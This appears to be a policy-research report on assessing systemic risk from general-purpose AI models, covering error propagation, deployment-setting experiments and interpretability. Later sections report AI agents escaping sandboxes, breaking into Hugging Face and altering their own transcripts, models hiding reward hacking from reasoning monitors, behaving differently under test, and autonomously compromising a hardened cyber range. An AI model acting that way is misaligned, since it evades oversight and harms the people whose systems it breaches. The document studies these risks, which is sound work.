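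Their general criterion replaces k with the spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the connections feed back into one another. In a pipeline without loops, the spectral radius is zero, so the criterion never indicates growth. But an error can travel the length of the pipeline and spoil the final product, so a provider shouldn't rely on the criterion alone.

Another assumption is that each system decides independently whether to accept an error, which is probably false for copies of the same model. For example, they might each have a 40% chance of accepting any error in one half of all errors, and always reject the other half. The average q is still 0.2 and the average kq 0.8, but kq is 1.6 for the errors they tend to accept. A shared weakness can therefore both cause many systems to fail together and help errors spread between them.

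Measurements of individual agents may help predict how errors spread through a system. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a method that combines each agent's measured response to errors into a prediction for the whole system. In the paper's experiments, the method predicted the relative strength of propagation, which would help an engineer choose between designs but not forecast the number of failures.

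Using different models to avoid shared faults may not be enough to prevent correlated harm. Nagaraj and Lee, of the US Federal Reserve System, show that even agents with nothing in common can cause it if they copy each other more under stress. For example, each agent might add 20% of its peers' average harm to its own in calm periods and 60% in turbulent ones. Average harm would then be 1.25 times its level without interaction in calm periods, and 2.5 times in turbulent ones. In their model, separating the agents into groups that face independent conditions reduces this risk. The paper is preliminary, and they describe fitting such models to real deployments as an unsolved problem.

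### Many decision-makers using one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that widespread use of one algorithm can make decisions worse even when the algorithm works normally and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use independent evaluators who disagree about the best candidate, the second firm still gets its own evaluator's first choice.

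The result depends on two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about first place, the candidate ranked first in either must still be better on average than the candidate ranked second in that ranking. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is an algorithm more accurate than people that each firm would rationally choose whatever the other did. Yet the two firms would make better hires on average if both used people.

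Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that such an algorithm exists, not that every better algorithm has this effect. A nearly perfect ranking would identify the two best candidates and eliminate the loss. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the firms' self-interested choices produce hires worth at least half as much as the best possible arrangement. They call this reassuring, although losing half the value would still be serious.

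The limit holds only if each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If a ranking violates this condition badly enough, there is no limit. A model that consistently underrates one group of applicants could violate it that badly, so known inadequacies are especially important when many firms use the same model. Both papers measure only the quality of the people hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that an applicant whom every firm rejects because of the same error suffers a separate harm.

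### What the comparison with finance adds

Economists developed the idea of systemic risk to explain how one bank's failure can bring down others. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues apply it to AI in a policy note that draws on their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. They start from five known causes of financial instability. Banks fund long-term assets with money that depositors can withdraw at once, many institutions are exposed to the same shocks, they are closely connected, some services have no substitute, and borrowing magnifies losses. Five features of AI could make these problems worse. The last column of the table relates each feature to the sources in this report, a comparison that Cecchetti and colleagues do not make.

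| Feature of AI | How it could amplify a shock | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration and barriers to entry | A few suppliers become central and are costly to replace | Deployment context |
| Model uniformity | Institutions take similar positions and react in the same way | Known inadequacies; interactions |
| Monitoring challenges | Supervisors miss indirect links between institutions | Limits of explainability |
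| Overreliance and excessive trust | Users follow outputs blindly and use AI for tasks it wasn't designed for | Deployment context; known inadequacies |
| Speed | Institutions react faster, leaving less time to stop a process | Deployment context; interactions |

The spreading model leaves out people's tendency to abandon an algorithm quickly once they see it make mistakes. If many investors have relied on one model, discovering a flaw could make them all sell at once, and the rush might do more damage than the flaw. Opacity makes this worse. Cecchetti and colleagues compare it to the collapse of the insurer AIG in 2008, when trading partners who couldn't see the company's exposures hurried to close their positions.

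The analogy has limits. Banks hold capital to absorb losses, and Cecchetti and colleagues suggest adjusting those requirements for AI. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, such as deaths, because nothing comparable can absorb it. Their proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the harmful action in time. The policy note describes possible effects of AI on the financial system but does not estimate their likelihood.

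Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, extend the idea beyond finance and describe four levels at which systemic risk from AI can arise:

- At the level of a single model, one biased model might distort hiring, lending and content moderation all at once.
- With multiple models, separate systems can fail in step because they learned from similar data or have similar designs.
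- When a company builds a model into a large platform, the platform can spread harmful output widely. Their example is Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on X.
- When an institution adopts a model, the model's faults can become part of how the institution works. Predictive policing software, for instance, can use biased records to decide where police resources go.

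These levels affect what a provider can observe. It can test its own model for bias, but it may not know what data a competitor used or how a police force acts on a prediction. At the higher levels, it needs information from platforms, customers or public authorities.

### Whether to assess the model or its deployment

If so much depends on things outside the model, it isn't obvious what a provider should assess. One answer is the model's capabilities. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for advanced AI, the AI Act's high-risk category concerns particular uses, while systemic risk concerns capabilities that could have widespread effects "before any specific deployment".

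The best argument for this approach is that a provider can test a model before release and correct it once for every product that will use it, whereas it can't foresee thousands of uses. A model's capabilities also set an upper limit on some dangers. If a model can't write working attack code under any conditions, careless deployment won't change that, though the provider must be confident that its tests drew out the model's best performance.

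Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that leads the victim to a harmful website or attachment. The email may look ordinary, and the model that writes it isn't shown the website. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails would be to make it refuse to write emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

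They limit this claim mostly to misuse, and make exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They think the argument also applies to accidents and bias, but less strongly. They agree that studying the model makes sense where people rely on flawed legal or medical advice, and this concession covers many known inadequacies.

In a direct reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that blanket rules are unhelpful because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. AI agents also weaken the argument that models lack the context to recognise misuse. An agent that researches a victim, writes the phishing email and takes over the account carries out most of the crime itself, so it could in principle recognise it.

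Explanations of risk that focus on capabilities also have to account for how widely a model is used. Two models with identical test scores carry different risks if one runs in ten hospitals and the other in a thousand, and capability tests don't measure that difference. The idea that capabilities set an upper limit on harm doesn't help with hallucinations or unreliable performance either, because there the harm comes from something the model cannot do well.

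Capability tests are therefore a sensible starting point for dangers such as cyberattacks, which require a model to have a particular skill. For correlated failures and spreading errors, a provider also needs to know how many deployments there are, what they share and how they connect. The Code allows for both, since its characteristics that contribute to systemic risk, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, include dependence on capabilities, dependence on reach, speed and the potential to cascade. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposes combining capability thresholds with safety benchmarks. This would widen the assessment, but benchmarks don't test the places where people use the model.

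### Legal criticism of the concept

Part of the confusion comes from the term "systemic risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and puts misuse in a separate category. The risk of a terrorist using AI to develop a biological weapon would therefore be a misuse risk in that report but a systemic risk in the Code. A provider that cites research on "systemic risk" should check which meaning the researchers intended.

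Legal scholars find the Act's definition of systemic risk unclear, especially the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three interpretations. Under the narrowest, the whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models, which excludes many serious risks because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Under the broadest, the capability only has to be present in advanced models, so even ordinary text generation counts, and large-scale hallucination or discrimination could qualify. They would prefer a broad rule of this kind, but conclude that the law requires an intermediate one, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.

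On that interpretation, a provider has to compare its model with less advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues think the law is wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. They would define systemic risk by its effects and decide separately which companies must carry out assessments. They point out that a model could lose its systemic-risk status when newer models overtake it, even if its deployments and dangers have not changed.

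Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do. Carey argues that this leaves companies to decide much of what the term means, and that separating models from AI systems creates a blind spot. The Act recognises systemic risk in the model, but the harm often occurs in a finished product, which may escape close oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for many products in those categories, so for now the model provider's assessment may be the only one under the Act that considers how a fault could spread.

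## Experiments that vary the deployment setting

Experiments can partly settle whether a provider should assess the model or its deployment. Researchers keep the model fixed and change one part of its setting, such as its users, tools, computing budget or supervision. If the results get much better or worse, capability tests alone can't predict how much harm the model will do. If researchers also assign people to settings at random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in results comes from the setting.

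### Users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

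The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person handled up to two scenarios, for 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another model played the patient.

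| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People without the models | Better than people with them (odds 1.76 times as high) | No significant difference from people with them |

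The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between the person and the model. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, far below their score when they could read the whole scenario. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. People also often left the model's correct suggestion out of their final answer.

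The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The gap of 60 percentage points in naming conditions probably exaggerates the problem. The scoring favoured long lists, because an answer counted as correct if any condition listed was relevant, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison because every answer had to be one of five options. The gap there was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with the control group is more worrying, because people with a model did no better on either measure than people without one.

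The study ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might prevent much of the first loss. The participants were also paid volunteers imagining an illness. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more carefully or might panic.

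Medical exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, didn't reliably show how real people would perform, which is the most useful finding for a provider. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored less than 20%. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, whereas real people varied much more. A ten-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a difference of only two or three points with people. For naming conditions, the simulated scores didn't predict the human ones at all. A provider that relied on the simulation would therefore misjudge both how often people go wrong and in which cases.

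### Why simulated cases can look so much better

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported much more favourable results. Its system, MAI-DxO, is a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the number of hard cases as 304 and the physicians' score without reference materials as 22%.

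These results are compatible with the British study because the Microsoft test avoids both points where information was lost in that study. MAI-DxO chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, so it doesn't depend on a patient knowing which symptoms matter. The benchmark also scores the system's own diagnosis, so nobody has to understand and act on it. Even the older models that Bean and colleagues used did very well when no person was involved.

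The two studies differ in too many other ways for the gap between their results to show the effect of users. MAI-DxO ran on newer models, had a scaffold, and faced much harder cases. Its human competitors were doctors, though not the specialists who would normally handle such cases. The British team's comparison of real and simulated patients better measures the effect of users, because the models and scenarios were the same. With real people, the share of answers that named a relevant condition fell from 60.7% to below 34.5%.

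Microsoft's study would be more useful to a hospital that lets a system direct the questioning, and the British one to a company offering a chatbot to people at home. Neither study followed real patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) stresses that the simulation didn't establish patient outcomes. According to 박, Microsoft has begun a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

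### Tools and scaffold

The comparison with doctors doesn't show how much of MAI-DxO's performance comes from the scaffold and how much from the model inside it. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), separates the two by testing the same models with and without the scaffold. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3. The costs are estimates of what the medical care would cost, not the price of running the model.

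| Setting for o3 | Correct diagnoses | Estimated medical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Without the scaffold | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| With the scaffold, cheaper configuration | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| With the scaffold, more expensive configuration | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The scaffold could therefore cut costs by more than two-thirds with about the same accuracy, or raise accuracy by seven percentage points at slightly lower cost. Across models from several companies, it raised accuracy by 11 points on average, a larger gain than o3's.

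凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October study, attributes much of the system's improvement to stronger underlying models, with the scaffold adding to their gains. A downstream provider can benefit from both by writing a better scaffold and switching to each new model as it comes out.

This affects any assessment that depends on a threshold. Suppose a provider requires extra precautions for any model that scores 80% on a test of some dangerous skill. A model that behaved like o3 would fall below the threshold when tested alone, but reach it once somebody built a good scaffold. The provider can test with the best scaffold it can build, or lower the threshold to leave a safety margin. The 11-point average is for medical diagnosis, though, and the right margin for cyberattacks could be much larger or smaller.

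The experiment also tests the scaffold as a whole, so a provider can't tell from it whether the gain came from the debate between agents, the instructions or the attention to costs. Isolating the effect of a single tool requires a comparison in which nothing else changes. Bean and colleagues' study doesn't provide one for internet search, because Command R+ could search the internet but was also a different model. Its users named no more relevant conditions than the other groups did, but that doesn't show that internet access was useless.

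### Computing power at the time of use

A model's performance depends on the computing used to run it as well as the computing used to train it. Whoever runs the model can let it reason for longer, work for more hours or start again after a failure. Starting again is especially effective when success is easy to recognise. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100 attempts, success is almost certain. Repeated attempts help an intruder, who knows when an attack has worked and can ignore the failures. They help much less with medical diagnosis, because a patient who receives 20 different diagnoses doesn't know which one is right.

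Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, show how a time limit could change a result. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

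*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, and the models had worked in the same way with that deadline, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded at least half the time, but GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in no more than half of its completed runs. The shorter test would have made GPT-6 Astra look unreliable, even though it only needed more time. An attacker who can afford a few hundred dollars has no reason to stop after a day, so a provider's tests should allow at least as much time and money as a plausible attacker would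 have.

AISI didn't vary the budget, so these figures don't measure how quickly success rises with spending. A larger budget could improve the results, for example by helping models succeed faster or letting a weaker model succeed. A better scaffold or human guidance might also help, as AISI acknowledges in the technical report that Zorz (2026) summarises in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

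### Human oversight

Two earlier experiments that Bean and colleagues describe give reason to doubt that a human reviewer will catch a model's mistakes, as providers often assume when they propose human review as a safeguard. In one, radiologists with AI assistance were no better at reading chest X-rays than radiologists without it. In the other, physicians who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than those who worked alone. In both, the AI was more accurate by itself than with a doctor.

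A person can make an accurate system worse by overruling it when it is right. Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The accuracy after review is:

accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils 10% of its correct answers, accuracy falls to 86%. To improve on the AI, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 5.6% of the correct answers. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the limit would be about 0.5%. By this measure, review becomes harder to do well as models improve.

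But average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so it doesn't show how many of the severe errors reviewers catch. A provider needs to know this to assess systemic risk, because a reviewer who spoils some harmless answers may still be worth having if they stop a rare action that would shut down a hospital. An experiment could measure it by planting known errors of different severity among correct answers.

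In the British study, people without medical training did only slightly better at choosing among the models' suggestions than if they had picked at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers. When asked to explain their decisions, two people seemed to have treated the model like a human adviser, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One participant held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, and some people steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes. The researchers drew these examples from a small set of transcripts, so they can't say how common such trust or caution is.

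If people defer to confident answers, reviewers in different organisations may accept the same error from the same model, so a provider shouldn't assume that their checks are independent.

### Reading a result by its conditions

Because of the test conditions, the Zero Energy result supports a narrower claim than that AI can now break into any well-defended company. The first column of the table summarises conditions that Zorz lists, and the other two columns are inferences from them.

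| Condition | Probable effect on the models' success | Where the result is most relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards were off | Increased it | Stolen models, or models whose safeguards someone has removed |
| Automated protection ran, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Increased it | Organisations with nobody watching the network |
| A setup error gave the models better starting access than intended | Increased it | Attackers who already have some access |
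| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent updates | Increased it | Organisations that are slow to update |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear | Few real organisations |
| Nobody guided the models | Decreased it | Attacks that run without supervision |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", as they would be in a public service. Testing without safeguards is still sensible, because a provider needs to know which capabilities the safeguards are holding back. A second test with safeguards on would show how well they work.

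The small network is the hardest condition to interpret. Real companies have old systems that nobody maintains and employees whom an attacker can deceive, which should make an attack easier. But they also have cloud-based security tools that Zero Energy lacked.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, so the favourable conditions alone didn't make the task easy and aren't a reason to dismiss the result. The test was also harder than AISI's previous ones. AISI describes its earlier simulated networks as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added defensive tools but still had no defenders.

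Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of winning 12 times out of 12, so a perfect score does not mean that the models would always succeed. That calculation covers only repeated attempts on the same network, not attempts on a network with a different design. To find out how much active defenders matter, AISI would have to run the same model on the same network with and without them. Models also sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which makes their behaviour there weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

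### From one setting to many

A controlled comparison can establish a cause. Bean and colleagues' randomized experiment is good evidence that access to the three models did not help people with the ten scenarios, and the o3 comparison is good evidence that the scaffold improved diagnosis on Microsoft's benchmark. But real settings vary far more than the ones tested. For example, the British scenarios covered common conditions, and Bean and colleagues accept that rarer ones might give different results.

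The Code calls for tests that reflect a model's expected conditions of use, but a provider can't test every combination of those conditions. Three kinds of user, three scaffolds, three computing budgets and three levels of oversight already make 81 combinations.

The effects of different deployment factors may depend on each other, so measuring each effect separately and adding them up could be misleading, although it would take fewer tests. A scaffold that prompts users for relevant symptoms might add little for a doctor who already reports them all, but a great deal for a patient who leaves half of them out. Similarly, extra computing time might help an attacker much less on a network where someone responds to the first alert. A provider that expects its model to run with a new scaffold and little supervision therefore needs to test that combination directly.

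## Experiments on how far a model can be explained

A provider can't test a model in every setting, but if it understood how the model produces its answers, it could predict the model's behaviour in untested settings. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (Anthropic, 2023) explains why this understanding is hard to reach. Engineers know the arithmetic inside a model exactly, but they don't know why so many simple calculations add up to a particular behaviour. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) still called techniques for explaining any given output "severely limited". Researchers can now read much more of what happens inside a model, but the reasoning that some of the newest models write out in plain language has become a less dependable guide to how they produce their answers.

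### Kinds of explainability

Explaining one output means finding out why a model gave a particular answer, such as why it told someone with symptoms of a brain bleed to lie down in a dark room. Understanding internal mechanisms means knowing how a model's components produce its behaviour in general. Disclosure means publishing facts about how the provider built the model, such as which data it used. A provider can do well at one and badly at another, since even a complete list of training data wouldn't explain why the model told that person to lie down.

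Disclosure should be the easiest, since the provider already has the facts, but published descriptions can be very general. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, which documents a 2025 model, describes the main training data as a large and diverse collection of web documents, code, images, audio and video. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on what they publish, applies a stricter standard, under which a company should name its five largest data sources by volume. A hospital that wants to know whether a model has seen enough scans from one group of patients could not find out from Google's description, and probably not from a list of five sources either.

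If nobody understands how a model works internally, its faults can go undetected before release. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an earlier paper's observation that people still discover problematic behaviours in large models years after training. By then, thousands of products may have the same fault. Poor disclosure makes this worse because outside testers don't know where to look.

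The cause of an incident can stay unknown. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a personal blog post (Henry, 2026), reports that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Part of the difficulty was therefore a lack of access rather than a scientific limit, and a provider could avoid that part by keeping the model available.

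Without a sound explanation of an individual output, a user can't tell when to distrust it. If wrong answers look like right ones, the user has to check them all to be safe, which removes much of the reason for using the model. A false explanation is worse than no explanation, because the user may trust it and stop checking.

### Whether written reasoning states what drove an answer

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. People, and simpler models that they trust more, can read these steps, which *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes as an accidental safety benefit. But reading the steps helps only if they mention what influenced the answer.

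*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals why it chose an answer. Researchers gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was almost certainly the reason, so the researchers could check whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded following a wrong hint. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

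Both models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are a hard case for this kind of monitoring because a model can often answer them without writing anything down. Longer tasks usually produce more text for a monitor to read. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Henry quotes, OpenAI estimated that its usual monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day earlier.

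Google's more recent evidence shows that training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

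| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In this case, shortcuts could be detected in the finished work, since a solution can show signs of one even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. The problem had grown by a quarter, but anyone who tracked only the telltale words would have thought it had more than halved.

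Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the first one. Because there were only two runs and shortcuts were measured indirectly, the exact percentages may not hold for other models. The direction of the effect matters more for policy. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

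Written reasoning can also become less useful without any such accident. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unlike hallucination, the loss of readable reasoning seems to get worse as models improve, so the resulting harm fits the Act's definition of systemic risk more easily.

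A provider can also fail to notice the problem because nobody has built a test for it. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over the content of its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

### Blind audits

Looking inside a model is one way to find what its written reasoning leaves out. To test whether this works, researchers need a model with a fault they know about and auditors who don't know what the fault is.

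In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring system that rated its answers. The model learned, for example, that the scorer gave higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, and added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong. Three could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

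The experiment shows that auditors can uncover a hidden objective without being told what it is. It is weaker evidence that access made the difference, because there were only four teams and the one that failed may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams also used several methods, including searches of the training data, so their success wasn't due to internal analysis alone. They knew there was a fault to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model has to decide when to stop looking. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises naturally.

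Access affects how a provider divides the work. A downstream provider that reaches a model through a cloud service usually has the same access as the fourth team. If a fault shows up only in the model's internals or training data, the company that built the model is often the only one that can find it.

### The 2026 findings on individual neurons

A model's neurons are small units that each take in numbers and output one number. A neuron "fires" when its output is far from zero. For years, researchers doubted that they could learn much from single neurons, because many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the research company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 Anthropic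 study of a small model.

Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models are understandable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak firings are included, and Cammarata describes the overall score as a rough pointer, not a precise measurement.

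*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tests whether descriptions of neurons match what the neurons do. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only these descriptions, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, measured against random text. When the researchers switched a neuron off, a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The prediction test is fairly easy, since a random passage will hardly ever trigger a neuron that responds to Colorado, for example. Passages about neighbouring states would better test whether the description is precise.

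*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, came to a similar conclusion by examining what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers of the model.

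That 1% may change with better tools. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' contributions with the J-lens, which shows which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The month before, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had introduced a version in *Circuits Updates* that finds those concepts more reliably.

Even if every neuron were readable, an engineer might still not understand the whole model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is far too many for a person to read. Researchers can instead trace the neurons that matter most for a particular answer.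 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons suit this purpose as well as the artificial units researchers had built to replace them. However, tracing only the most important neurons could miss the cause of a fault.

The practical results so far are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for that task, so a provider that only needs a filter doesn't need to understand the model.

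Their most important finding for risk assessment is that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are training methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared to hide that knowledge instead. A model that still has the knowledge but doesn't show it can score as low on a test as one that has lost it. A provider that publishes such a model's weights may therefore be releasing a capability it thinks it has removed.

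All these neuron studies used open models. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on closed models with unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

### From full explanation to narrower tools

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. Lindsey says the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Written reasoning may become harder to monitor, and recent incidents have created a need to find out why models misbehaved. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems.

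Narrower questions are easier to answer and check. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to two-choice questions after a user suggested a harmful purpose. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers identified an internal mechanism that seemed responsible, and intervening on it raised accuracy to 93%. Intervening on an irrelevant mechanism should have changed little, so their explanation accounts for most of the effect on these 129 questions, but not the last seven percentage points. They present the work as preliminary.

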